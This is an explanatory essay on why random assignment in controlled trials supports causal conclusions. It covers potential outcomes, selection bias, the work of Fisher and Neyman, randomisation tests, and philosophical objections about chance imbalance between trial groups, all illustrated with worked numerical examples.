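# Why a dice roll counts as a cause: randomised assignment and interventions without an agent

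## What is puzzling about a dice roll that causes something?

A randomised controlled trial is an experiment in which researchers use a chance device to determine who receives a treatment. The device can be a die, a coin or a pack of cards, though today it is usually a computer's random number generator. Medical researchers rely on these trials to find out whether drugs, operations and screening programmes work, and agricultural scientists, psychologists and economists run them too.

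Maria has pneumonia and agrees to join a trial of a new drug. A nurse rolls a die to decide her treatment. If the number is odd, Maria will get the new drug on top of the usual care. Otherwise she will get only the usual care. The die shows a three, Maria takes the drug, and ten days later she is well. Several hundred other patients go through the same procedure, and a larger share of those on the drug recover. The investigators conclude that the drug causes recovery, and most doctors will believe them. The same doctors would be much warier of an equally large gap in hospital records, where physicians had chosen which patients got the drug.

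It is puzzling that a dice roll can cause something, because causing seems to require someone who wants a result and acts to get it. A physician with years of training and Maria's chart in hand fits that description, but a die has no goals and no knowledge of pneumonia. Yet investigators usually learn more about what the drug causes when a roll decides who gets it than when a physician chooses freely and carefully.

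The link between causing and doing goes beyond ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the common-sense idea that if smoking causes cancer, then getting people to stop smoking should be a way to reduce cancer. Scientists who write about experiments rely on the same idea, and some philosophers have even explained the notion of a cause in terms of what a free agent could bring about. If causes are things that agents use to get results, it is fair to ask what role a die, which is not an agent, could have in causing anything.

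### Three claims about one roll

Much of the puzzle comes from running together three claims that Maria's story contains:

- The roll caused Maria to get the drug.
- The roll was an intervention on who gets the drug.
- The drug causes recovery.

The truth of each depends on how events are connected with one another. None of them depends on a will standing behind the events.

The easiest claim to accept is that the roll caused Maria to get the drug. If the die had shown a four, the nurse would have given her only the usual care. People readily say that frost burst a pipe, even though frost has no intentions. People designed Maria's trial, and the nurse read the number and fetched the drug, but none of them chose the drug for Maria. The designers set the rule for turning numbers into treatments and left the number to the die.

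Calling the roll an intervention is a stronger claim than calling it a cause. In everyday speech an intervention is a deliberate act, as when a teacher steps into a fight. In the theory of causation it is a change to one variable, made so that any resulting change in the outcome must come through that variable. A physician's decision can cause Maria to get the drug just as surely as the roll does without being an intervention in this sense. Suppose the physician gives the drug only to patients who look strong enough to tolerate it. Those patients will recover more often than the rest even if the drug is useless, because they were stronger to begin with. Whether a cause of treatment is also an intervention depends on where it comes from and what else it is tied to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes what is needed as "an appropriately exogenous causal process", where exogenous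 means coming from outside the system under study, and so unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. This definition does not require human action.

The claim that the drug causes recovery is not about the die. If the pill were worthless, the claim would be false, but the rolls would still determine who took it and would still be interventions. A drug that works also works when nobody rolls a die and physicians prescribe it by judgment. The roll matters only to people who want to find out whether the drug works.

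So the die's lack of purposes doesn't undermine any of the three claims. It somewhat strengthens the case for counting the roll as an intervention, because a patient's prospects usually influence the choice of treatment through someone's purpose, such as treating the sickest first or sparing the frail.

### Two outcomes, one of them never seen

"The drug causes recovery" needs a more exact meaning before anybody can test it. The drug is the treatment, whose effect is in question, and recovery is the outcome, which the investigators measure. In *Causal Inference*, a textbook for health and social scientists, Hernán and Robins (2020) use two patients to explain when a treatment affects an outcome. Zeus receives a new heart on 1 January and dies five days later. If we somehow knew that he would have been alive on that day without the transplant, we could conclude that the transplant caused his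 death. Hera also receives a new heart and is alive five days later, but she would have been alive without it too, so the transplant had no effect on her survival over those five days.

Zeus and Hera each have two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the transplant and Y(0) is the outcome without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, while Hera has 0 for both. A treatment has a causal effect on a person when that person's two potential outcomes differ. This definition does not depend on who or what assigned the treatment.

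We rarely know both of a person's potential outcomes. Zeus had the transplant, so his outcome with it, Y(1), is on record, but his outcome without it, Y(0), never happened and could not be recorded. Maria took the drug and got well, and nobody will ever observe whether she would have got well on the usual care alone. Neither a bigger trial nor better instruments would change this.

The definition also assumes that each person has just one Y(1) and one Y(0), which is not always true. Hernán and Robins imagine a Zeus who would survive his transplant if Hera did not have one, but would die if she did, because her operation upsets him. They also imagine a Zeus who lives if one surgeon operates and dies if another does. In these cases, the effect of the transplant on Zeus has no single value until we specify whether Hera has a transplant, or which surgeon operates on him. Other people's treatment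 matters in practice with infectious diseases, since one person's vaccination can protect their neighbours.

Because investigators can't measure individual effects, they try to estimate the average causal effect, which is the average, over a group of people, of the difference between each person's two potential outcomes. This average can be zero even when the effects on most of the group are large. Hernán and Robins give an example with 20 members of Zeus's extended family, pretending to know both outcomes for everyone. Ten would die if all 20 received new hearts, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the operation would kill six people who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. It would make no difference to the other eight.

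The average of the individual differences, here (6 − 6)/20, always equals the difference between the two group averages, here 10/20 − 10/20. Nobody can compute the individual differences, because that would require both outcomes for every person. But a trial can estimate the two averages by observing some people with the treatment and others without it, provided that each set of people fairly represents the whole group.

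It also limits what Maria's trial can establish. If we conclude from a trial that "the drug causes recovery", we mean that it raises the recovery rate on average among people like those who took part. The trial doesn't show whether the drug caused Maria's own recovery, and she may well be one of the patients who would have recovered anyway.

### Why hospitals look bad for people's health

It is hard to find people who can stand in for the whole group. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of a textbook by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, shows why by asking whether hospitals make people healthier. In a large American health survey from 2005, people reported whether they had spent a night in hospital in the past year and rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 people who had been in hospital gave an average rating of 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not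 gave an average of 2.07. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that hospitals make people ill. Sampling error cannot explain it, because the gap is almost 59 times its standard error.

The obvious explanation is that people go to hospital because they are ill. In terms of potential outcomes, the gap is the sum of the effect of the stay on those who had one and the gap that would have existed if nobody had gone to hospital, which economists call selection bias. Suppose, for illustration, that a stay improves a patient's rating by 0.30. Then the people who went would have averaged 3.09 without it, which is 1.02 worse than the people who stayed at home, and the survey's gap of 0.72 is 1.02 minus 0.30. The comparison would make the hospital look harmful even though it helped its patients. But a stay that worsened the rating by 0.30, with a selection bias of 0.42, would fit the survey equally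 well, so the two averages cannot show whether the hospital helped or harmed its patients.

Earlier illness is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, and so distorts the comparison. Vandenbroucke argues in *The history of confounding* that investigators bring almost all of their reasoning about confounders to the data beforehand. The hospital case fits this, because a reader can't learn from the survey's two averages that sick people seek out hospitals and has to know it already. An investigator who knows it can try to compare people who were equally ill at the start, but only as far as the survey recorded how ill they were, and can account only for the confounders that came to mind.

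A physician choosing a drug for Maria is in the same position as the people who decide to go to hospital. The choice will depend on her fever, her age, her other illnesses and perhaps whether someone is at home to look after her, all of which affect how she will do. Considering these factors is good medicine, but it makes the physician's choices a poor basis for comparing drugs. A more perceptive physician may well make the comparison worse by noticing signs of a patient's prospects that never get into the records.

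The die roll is exogenous. Its causes, such as the flick of the nurse's wrist and the bounce off the table, have nothing to do with Maria's lungs. The blog post *Free will and randomness* (2023) argues that people's choices feel free to them but remain tied to their circumstances in ways they do not fully understand, while gambling devices break with the past more thoroughly than a mind can, because they are built around symmetry and physical processes that discard information. Rolling the die breaks the link between Maria's past and her treatment, though her past still affects her recovery.

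### From crop plots to patients

Assigning treatments by chance became a method in agriculture in the 1920s and 1930s, to deal with variation in soil. If one variety of wheat grows on better ground than another, we can't tell from its higher yield whether the variety is better. Soil is then a confounder, just as earlier illness is.

Jerzy Neyman, a young statistician at an agricultural institute in Poland, set up the theory in a 1923 paper. It appeared in English only decades later, under his fuller surname, as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman supposed that every plot in a field has an unknown potential yield for each variety a farmer might sow there, although the farmer will see only one of these yields. He pictured an urn for each variety, holding one ball for every plot with that plot's potential yield written on it. When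 somebody draws a plot's ball from one urn, the balls for that plot vanish from all the others, so nobody sees the potential outcomes written on them.

Neyman used random drawing as a mathematical model. Ronald Fisher, the statistician at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, insisted that experimenters should actually do it. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, point out that in 1923 neither man wrote about carrying out randomisation. Fisher analysed an experiment that year with a chessboard layout, which put different treatments as close together as possible. By 1925 he was arguing that plots laid out on any prearranged system could not give a valid test. Neyman later credited Fisher with recognising that an experiment without randomisation has little value. Charles Sanders Peirce and his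 student Joseph Jastrow had used shuffled cards in the 1880s to decide whether to add or remove weight in a study of the sense of pressure, but the practice did not continue, as Nancy Hall notes in *R. A. Fisher and his advocacy of randomization*.

Sir John Russell, the director of Rothamsted, wrote that randomising was impossible in practice, though he let Fisher try it on the station's fields. At least partly in reply to Russell, Fisher published an essay in 1926 that told experimenters to arrange their plots "deliberately at random" (quoted in Qingyuan Zhao's *The origin of randomization*). According to Speed (1990), *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher could not then have pointed to a single experiment successfully designed and analysed on his principles. By 1935, when he published *The Design of Experiments*, national agricultural research organisations in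 many countries were using those principles. The book contains his famous test of a lady who claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In his account of the test, reprinted as Fisher (1956), *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, he insisted that the order of the cups be "not determined arbitrarily by human choice" but by the apparatus of games of chance, such as dice.

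Medicine adopted the method by more than one route. Donald Mainland, who became a distinguished statistician and trialist, learned of Fisher's work from an agricultural experimentalist (Matthews, 2026). In Britain the main figure was Austin Bradford Hill, who designed trials for the Medical Research Council in the 1940s, including the famous trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Chalmers (2003) traces Hill's reasons to a practical worry that the people enrolling patients might foresee the next assignment and act on it. In a late memoir quoted by Matthews (2026), Hill admitted deliberately leaving the word "randomization" out of the first edition of his textbook, because he was trying to persuade doctors to run controlled trials of the very simplest form and did not want to scare them.

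## How does a dice roll make a comparison fair?

Hill had some reason to fear that the word "randomization" would scare doctors off, because they have to give up choosing which patients get the drug. In exchange, they can interpret the result of the comparison as an effect of the drug, for a reason that takes only a few lines of algebra to show.

### The two parts of an observed gap

In any study that compares treated with untreated people, the investigators can work out two averages: the average of Y(1) among those who got the treatment, and the average of Y(0) among those who did not. They report the gap between the two. To see what the gap consists of, we can bring in a third average that nobody can observe, the average of Y(0) among the treated, meaning how the treated people would have done without the treatment. Subtracting this number and then adding it back leaves the gap unchanged:

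observed gap = [Y(1) among the treated − Y(0) among the treated] + [Y(0) among the treated − Y(0) among the untreated]

Each term here is an average. The first bracket is the effect of the treatment on the people who got it. The second, the selection term, is the selection bias in the hospital survey. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for every study.

Suppose 400 patients have pneumonia, 200 with severe cases and 200 with mild ones. A new drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points for both kinds of patient, from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 70% to 80% in mild ones. Doctors give it mostly to the sickest, so 150 severe and 50 mild patients receive it. The table compares the results with those when the treated and untreated groups each have 100 severe and 100 mild patients.

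| | Severe cases recovered | Mild cases recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose: drug | 60 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Doctors choose: no drug | 15 of 50 | 105 of 150 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Even split: drug | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Even split: no drug | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

When the doctors choose who gets the drug, it looks harmful by 10 points. We invented the patients, so we can calculate both brackets. Without the drug, 45 of the 150 severe patients and 35 of the 50 mild ones in the treated group would have recovered, which is 80 of 200, or 40%. With the drug, 50% recovered, so the effect on the treated is 50 − 40 = +10 points. The selection term is 40 − 60 = −20 points, because the doctors picked a sicker group to treat. The two terms add up to −10. With the even split, half of each group would have recovered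 without the drug, so the selection term is zero and the gap is the true effect of +10.

Real doctors produce the same pattern. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) describes a 1986 study of two operations for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), and a less invasive puncture succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet open surgery did better for both smaller stones (93% to 87%) and larger ones (73% to 69%). Surgeons had used it on 77% of the patients with larger stones, which are harder to treat, but on only 24% of those with smaller stones. If we weight each operation's success rates by the mix of stones among all 700 patients, open surgery comes out at about 83% and the puncture at about 78%.

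As with the hospital survey, the correction is only as accurate as the records. If the surgeons also sent frailer patients to one of the operations and nobody wrote that down, the corrected figures are wrong too.

### What the roll does to the selection term

Suppose a die now decides who gets the drug. Each patient comes into the trial with a pair of potential outcomes, and that pair has no effect on how the die lands. Patients who would recover anyway therefore have the same chance of getting the drug as patients who would not. Statisticians say the assignment is independent of the potential outcomes.

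Random assignment is independent of the pair Y(1) and Y(0), the outcomes each patient would have with and without the drug, which are fixed before the assignment. Recovery itself can still depend on the drug. The assignment determines which of the two outcomes the investigators see, so if the drug works, patients who get it should recover more often.

If the assignment is independent of Y(0), the average Y(0) is, on average, the same among the treated and the untreated, so the selection term, which is the expected difference between them, is zero. The same reasoning applies to Y(1). The effect on the people who got the drug is therefore, on average, the effect on everybody in the trial, and the gap between the groups estimates the average causal effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) states the result as a theorem and warns that selection bias remains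 in trials where people do not follow the protocol, for instance by not taking the drug they were assigned.

That argument depends on the phrase "on average", and a trial small enough to write out in full makes its meaning clear. Ann recovers only if she gets the drug. Ben stays ill either way, and Cora and Dev recover either way. The drug makes a difference to one patient in four, so its average effect is +25 percentage points. A chance device picks two of the four for treatment, with all six possible pairs equally likely.

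| Treated pair | Treated who recover | Untreated who recover | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50 |
| Ann and Cora | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | +50 |
| Ann and Dev | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | +50 |
| Ben and Cora | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Ben and Dev | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Cora and Dev | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +100 |

The six gaps add up to 150, so their average is 25, the true effect. No single draw gives 25, and one makes a useful drug look harmful, so with four patients the result of any one roll is close to worthless. But the method is unbiased, because each patient is in the treated pair in exactly three of the six draws. In the long run, every patient's Y(1) therefore counts equally, and so does every patient's Y(0).

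Splawa-Neyman gave essentially this proof for plots of wheat in 1923, using the urns with the vanishing balls. The proof treats the potential yields as fixed numbers and only the drawing as random, so it does not require yields to follow a bell curve, a condition that agricultural writers of the time often thought necessary.

The unseen outcome still makes the margin of error hard to estimate. How much the gap varies from draw to draw depends partly on how the two potential yields of a plot are related, which no experiment can measure because each plot has only one recorded yield. Neyman advised assuming the closest possible relation, knowing that this would often make the margin too wide. Ding gives the modern version, which leaves out the term that depends on how much the effect differs from person to person. In Ann's trial, the true variance of the gap, measured in proportions, is 0.23,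 and the modern formula gives 0.29 on average. Ding points out that too wide a margin is usually harmless but can be serious when the outcome is a side effect, because a real harm may be mistaken for chance variation.

In the 400-patient example the drug helped everyone equally. When a treatment's effect varies, a well-informed choice of patients misleads in a second way, because the patients chosen benefit more than the average patient would. Ding simulates 500 patients whose scores a treatment lowers by about 0.5 on average, although some of them gain from it. A "perfect doctor" knows each patient's effect and treats only those whose scores it won't lower. The treated patients then score 2.17 higher than the untreated, so a treatment that harms the average patient looks beneficial. In the population these patients come from, the people the perfect doctor picks gain about 0.6 from treatment,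 but they would also have outscored the rest by about 1.6 without it. A "clueless doctor" who flips a coin for each patient gets a gap of −0.55, close to the true average effect. Patients would be right to prefer the perfect doctor, but the clueless doctor's records give a better estimate of what the treatment would do if everybody took it.

### Fisher's second use for the roll

Neyman's argument is about estimating the size of an effect. Fisher also wanted to use the roll to judge whether a result might be a coincidence.

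Suppose a chance device picks four of the eight patients in a small trial to get the drug. Those four recover and the other four do not. Fisher's method starts by assuming that the drug has no effect on anyone, so that Y(1) and Y(0) are the same for each patient. Statisticians call this the sharp null hypothesis because it specifies every missing outcome. The four who recovered would have recovered without the drug, and the four who stayed ill would have stayed ill with it. Under this hypothesis, the random assignment decided who got the drug but had no effect on who recovered.

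There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four of the eight patients one after another. Each set of four turns up in 24 orders, so there are 1,680 ÷ 24 = 70 possible sets. If the drug did nothing, only one of those sets consists of the four patients who were going to recover anyway, so a result this striking had a 1 in 70 chance of happening, or about 1.4%. The lady in the tea-tasting test had the same chance of picking out the four milk-first cups by guessing.

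*A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) repeats the statistician Donald Rubin's description of the method as a "stochastic proof by contradiction". In an ordinary proof by contradiction, one assumes the opposite of a claim and derives something impossible. Here one derives something improbable, which is weaker, and the experimenter has to decide how improbable is enough. The 1.4% is the probability of seeing such a result if the drug is useless, though readers often mistake it for the probability that the drug is useless.

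Suppose instead that three of the four treated patients recover, and one of the four untreated. There are 16 sets of four that give this result. Fisher argued that the count must also include any better result, because a middling result can be rare but unimpressive if better ones come up often. Adding the one perfect set makes 17 in 70, or 24%, which would convince few people. With only six patients, three of them treated, even a perfect result has 1 chance in 20, which only just reaches the conventional 5% mark. With twelve, an imperfect result can reach it. If five of the six treated patients recover and only one of the six untreated does, the count is 37 sets out of 924, or 4%. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) adds that when the outcome is simply yes or no, it makes no difference how the experimenter measures the gap, since every measure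 gives the same count.

A trial of ordinary size has too many possible assignments to list. There are more than 10^29 ways to split a hundred patients into halves. So a computer shuffles the labels "treated" and "untreated" thousands of times, leaves the outcomes alone, and records how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Ding does this with an American experiment, from the economist Robert LaLonde's work, that randomly assigned places on a job training programme. About 0.2% of 10,000 shuffles produced an earnings gap at least as large as the real one between the trainees and the others.

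*Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (Zhong, 2025) quotes Neyman's 1935 verdict that the hypothesis under test, the sharp null, was "uninteresting and academic". Zeus's family illustrates his objection. The average effect there was zero, but the sharp null was false because the transplant made a difference to twelve of the twenty. Strong evidence against the sharp null is evidence that the treatment affected someone, but whether the treatment is worth giving depends on the average effect, which Neyman's method estimates. Fisher's test has the clear advantage that its probability is exact even for eight patients, while the usual margins of error for an average rely on approximations that are good only when the numbers are large.

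### Causes that nobody listed

Neither method requires knowing what else affects recovery, though elsewhere in the study of causes that is the main question. In the kidney stone study, the comparison favoured the wrong treatment until stone size was taken into account. In a non-randomised version of LaLonde's job training data, the comparison group comes from outside the experiment. The trainees earned about $8,500 less than that group, but after adjusting for all ten recorded background facts, Ding finds that they earned about $1,070 more. There are 1,024 possible choices of which of the ten facts to adjust for, and the analyst has to defend one of them.

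Fisher thought that no list of the causes that might influence an experiment's result could be complete, because they were "strictly innumerable". In the tea test, the cups would differ in thickness, the tea would grow stronger between the first pouring and the last, and the temperature would drift. The experimenter could remove any one of these differences with enough trouble and expense, but could not remove every possible difference. Fisher thought the experimenter should spend limited resources on reducing the important differences and deliberately ignore others.

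The disturbing causes can be safely ignored only because of the roll. Fisher's argument for this starts from the assumption that every disturbing cause has acted before the assignment takes place. In the eight-patient trial, age, lungs, nursing and luck would together have settled which four patients will recover, perhaps so completely that with a useless drug Patients 2, 3, 5 and 8 are certain to get well. The device then picks four patients for the drug, and it has exactly 1 chance in 70 of picking those same four. That chance stays the same however strong or numerous the causes are, and whether or not medicine has discovered them, so nobody has to name them.

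The same argument explains what goes wrong without the roll. Fisher imagines that every cup with the milk in first also has sugar in it, and none of the others has. The lady could then sort the cups perfectly by sweetness without tasting the milk. She would only have to guess which group had the milk in first, so her chance of complete success rises from 1 in 70 to 35 in 70. In a drug trial, the sugar corresponds to anything that goes together with the drug, such as milder illness. The die breaks up such combinations if they existed before the roll. It can't prevent new ones that somebody introduces afterwards, for example by nursing the treated patients more attentively, and Fisher counted these as the experimenter's avoidable errors.

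### Where the odds come from

The 1 in 70 rests on the fact that the device gave each set of four the same chance, whereas most probabilities in science rest on a model of the world that might be wrong. Zhong describes the validity of the test as depending only on the physical act of randomisation, with no assumption about how outcomes are distributed. If a sceptic doubts the number, the investigators can show how the device worked. There is no comparable way to check whether the kidney surgeons took account of something they never wrote down.

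The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, among others, thought the physical act of randomising unnecessary. He wrote that a haphazard arrangement of the cups would do in the tea test. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, asks what "haphazard" means. If it means that all 70 sequences are equally likely, then it is randomisation. If it doesn't, some sequences are likelier than others in a way that depends on Lindley's habits of thought, and those habits become part of the experiment. Senn quotes a letter in which Fisher described this danger. Suppose an experimenter tests the public for telepathy by thinking of the queen of diamonds and asking thousands of radio listeners to guess the card. Considerably more than 1 in 52 will be right, because people name red cards more often than black ones. Neither the experimenter nor the listeners need notice that they share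 this habit.

A doctor who tries to pick patients haphazardly is in much the same position, and can also see the patients. This is why *What is a randomization test?* (2022) reserves that name for cases in which somebody really did randomise. The same counting on other data is a "quasi-randomization test", and its odds are only as good as the assumption that the assignment behaved like a random draw. In James Lind's scurvy trial of the 1740s, two of twelve sailors got oranges and lemons, and only those two recovered. Ding counts this among the earliest randomised experiments and works out the odds as 1 in 66, since there are 66 ways to pick two sailors from twelve. But Lind wrote that two of the worst cases were given sea water, which does not sound like a random draw. The fruit certainly worked, but the figure of 1 in 66 assumes that Lind chose his sailors at random, which he probably didn't.

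If patients were assigned by a random draw, the odds of that draw can also be used to check more elaborate methods. Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, gives the example of ten patients split evenly into two groups, which can be done in 252 ways. The most extreme result in either direction then has a probability of 2 in 252, about 0.8%. If a statistical model of such a trial gives a much smaller probability, Senn considers it suspect, because the extra confidence must have come from the model's assumptions.

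Fisher had reached the idea of calculating odds from the experiment itself through a farming problem, which Speed reconstructs from the 1926 essay. An acre with manure yields 10% more than the similar acre beside it. To know whether that is unusual, a farmer would have to know how often two such acres differ by 10% when neither has manure. Fisher reckoned that answering this directly would take about 500 years of records, or ten years for someone willing to trust the standard theory of errors. He then proposed a way to do without the records. If the experiment has several plots of each kind, the differences between plots treated alike can be used instead.

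This works only if pairs of plots with the same treatment are neither more nor less alike than pairs with different treatments. Neat layouts tend to violate this condition. Speed reports that a square with each variety running along a diagonal generally makes the error look too small, and one that spreads the varieties by knight's moves generally makes it look too large. Randomising meets the condition because it gives every plot the same chance of being next to any other treatment.

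William Gosset, the brewery statistician who published as "Student", never accepted this trade-off. He held until his death in 1937 that a carefully balanced layout gave a more precise comparison, and that the flaw in its estimate of error was more theoretical than practical. Speed thinks he was right about the layout that started the quarrel, in which two varieties grow in alternating half-width strips. Speed also objects that the 500 years of records would have captured how yields vary from one year to the next, while plots within a single field in a single summer vary much less. Randomising gives valid odds for the comparison the experimenters ran, but a farmer deciding about manure also has to think about next year's weather.

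## Is randomising still worthwhile when chance can leave the groups unequal?

Gosset's quarrel with Fisher was about precision, but some philosophers have raised a more basic doubt. Investigators usually run a trial only once, and their single roll may put quite different patients into the two groups without anyone finding out. In the tiny trial with Ann, Ben, Cora and Dev, the six possible gaps averaged out to the true effect, but no single draw gave it.

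Peter Urbach pressed this doubt in 1985. John Worrall took it up from 2002 in a series of papers about evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks randomised trials at or near the top of the evidence doctors should use. Worrall criticised, among others, the philosopher David Papineau, who had argued in 1994 that randomising makes every other cause of the outcome probabilistically independent of the treatment. Papineau meant that this independence would appear in the long run, if investigators kept repeating the experiment. Worrall accepted that the groups might even out over an endless series of trials, but thought this didn't help people who had run only one.

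Worrall also argued that although a roll may be unlikely to leave any particular cause badly unequal, there may be indefinitely many causes, so the chance that it leaves at least one unequal could be high. Fuller (2019) calculates an example in *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*. If a cause counts as balanced when the difference between the groups is within the range that chance produces 95 times in 100, the probability that fourteen unrelated causes are all balanced is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Dozens of genes influence most of the outcomes that medical researchers study, so in most trials at least one cause is probably unequal.

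Urbach and Worrall concluded that investigators should match the groups on every factor they suspect, and that rolling dice adds nothing after that. Urbach thought any method of dividing the patients would do if there was no evidence that it produced unequal groups. Someone with no stake in the result could divide them, or the investigators could go by order of arrival or the side on which people part their hair. Both philosophers granted that a dice roll keeps doctors from steering patients into a particular group, but these other methods do that too.

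### What an unlucky roll can do

Assignment by dice roll does leave groups unequal. Whether randomising is still worthwhile depends on how unequal they are and whether the investigators have already allowed for the difference.

Half of the 400 pneumonia patients in the earlier example are severe cases, and a chance device picks 200 of the 400 for the drug. On average, 100 of those 200 are severe cases, with a standard deviation of 5 from draw to draw. If the treated group has 105 severe cases, the untreated group has 95, so their shares of severe cases differ by 5 percentage points (52.5% against 47.5%). The recovery rate is 40 percentage points lower for severe patients than for mild ones, so this difference lowers the treated group's recovery rate by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points relative to the untreated group's.

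Investigators report their result with a standard error, which estimates how far the observed gap typically falls from the true effect. With 60% recovering in one group of 200 and 50% in the other, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 5 points. That figure already includes the 2 points from severity. Unrelated sources of variation add up as squares, so severity contributes 4 of about 24.5, and everything else that makes one patient recover and another not contributes 20.5. The investigators calculate the standard error from how much patients vary within each group, and that variation already includes the effects of unknown causes.

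A long list of causes can also do only limited harm, because recovery is a yes-or-no outcome and can vary only so much. Suppose the causes are unrelated to one another and each is present in half the patients. Then at most six of them could be as strong as severity, because six would account for nearly all the variation in who recovers. If there were a thousand, all equally strong, none could shift the recovery rate by more than about 3 percentage points. In *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, Maziarz argues more generally that individual causes may well be unequal between the groups while their combined influence is roughly equal, because some push one way and some the other. Large differences in the combined influence are unlikely, and investigators can calculate how unlikely. Maziarz calls this balance "in the statistical sense".

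A larger trial also reduces imbalance due to chance, but not imbalance due to doctors' choices. With 20,000 patients in each group, the standard deviation of the difference in severe cases falls from 5 percentage points to half a point. When the doctors chose, 75% of the treated and 25% of the untreated were severe cases, and a hundred times as many patients would not change that difference. The same is true of repeating the study. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, a later restatement of the critics' case, observes that physicists in doubt replicate rather than randomise, and that many findings from randomised trials have failed to replicate. Replication works well against an unlucky roll, because the second roll is independent of the first, but doctors who prefer to treat the sickest will probably do so again in the second study.

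The critics are right about very small trials. Maziarz quotes an example from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a coin decides which of two heart attack patients gets the drug lidocaine. With or without the drug, one patient will die within 72 hours and the other will survive. Lidocaine will therefore look either perfectly effective or perfectly deadly, depending on how the coin lands. But no competent investigator would draw a conclusion from this trial, because a useless drug would produce a result at least as striking every time.

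### Does every cause have to be equal?

Worrall assumes that a fair comparison needs each cause to be equally common in both groups. Fuller agrees that real trials rarely achieve this balance, but uses an imaginary pair of studies called CONFOUND to argue that it is the wrong goal.

In both studies the outcome is a marker in the patients' blood. The body makes it from a precursor protein with the help of an enzyme, so a person ordinarily needs both to have the marker. The investigators want to know whether some exposure produces the marker. The table gives the facts they can't see.

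| | Has both | Precursor only | Enzyme only | Neither | Marker present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, exposed | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Study 1, unexposed | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Study 2, exposed | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Study 2, unexposed | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

In the first study, the exposure does nothing. Half of each group has the precursor and half of each group has the enzyme, so both causes are balanced. But the exposed people who have one protein also have the other, while nobody in the unexposed group has both, so the marker turns up only among the exposed. Investigators who trust balance will wrongly conclude that the exposure produces the marker.

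In the second study the exposure does produce the marker, because it resembles the precursor and the enzyme converts it too. But the precursor is badly unbalanced, at 75% against 25%, so the same investigators would refuse to draw any conclusion. A quarter of each group has both proteins and would have the marker anyway. Another quarter of the exposed group has only the enzyme, and these people have the marker because of the exposure. So balance in every cause is neither enough for a sound conclusion nor necessary for one.

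Fuller instead asks whether a person has any complete set of causes that would bring about the outcome without the exposure. A person either has one or doesn't, so this is a single variable, however many genes and habits go into it. In a drug trial, the patients who have one are those who would recover without the drug (their Y(0) is recovery). A dice roll can still divide these patients unequally, but listing more causes doesn't make that more likely. We can conclude that the drug helped somebody as long as the groups differ less in their share of these patients than in their recovery rates.

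The first CONFOUND study also counts against the advice to match the groups without randomising. With 20 people in each group, ten of the 40 would have both proteins. A random split would put all ten in the exposed group about once in 4,600 draws. Matching the groups on each protein separately would not rule out that arrangement.

### Why investigators need known odds and not equal groups

Senn, in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, illustrates the point with an asthma trial that contains two comparisons of the same two treatments. Seventy-one patients took both treatments on different occasions, so each patient's results could be compared with their own, which balances every gene and the patient's whole earlier life. Another 74 patients took only one treatment, with 37 on each. The outcome was how many litres of air a patient could blow out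 in one second. Martinez and Teira (2024), in *Why Experimental Balance Is Still a Reason to Randomize*, give 95% intervals for the difference between the treatments of 0.10 to 0.23 litres for the patients who took both and 0.02 to 0.74 litres for the separate groups.

The best single estimate from the separate groups was about 0.2 litres too high, if the other estimate is nearly right. But the investigators claimed only that the true value lay somewhere in the interval, which was wide and included the better estimate. The unequal groups had made their result less precise, and they could see how much less from the width of the interval.

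Senn concludes that if we knew all the causes were balanced, the usual analysis of a trial would be invalid. The 71 patients who took both treatments are an example. If a statistician analyses their results as though they came from two separate groups of 71, the estimate stays the same but the interval becomes much too wide, because the formula allows for differences between patients that cancel out when each patient is compared with himself or herself.

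Investigators should still adjust for an imbalance they can see. Suppose the roll in the pneumonia trial put 110 severe cases in the treated group and 90 in the untreated. A difference at least that large, in either direction, turns up in about 6 of every 100 random assignments. At the recovery rates given earlier, 116 of the 200 treated patients recover (58%) and 104 of the 200 untreated (52%), so the drug seems to add 6 points. Comparing severe cases with severe and mild with mild gives the true 10 points. The 5-point standard error was an average over balanced and unbalanced assignments, and these investigators know that theirs was unbalanced on severity. Adjusting for severity also lowers the standard error to about 4.5 points.

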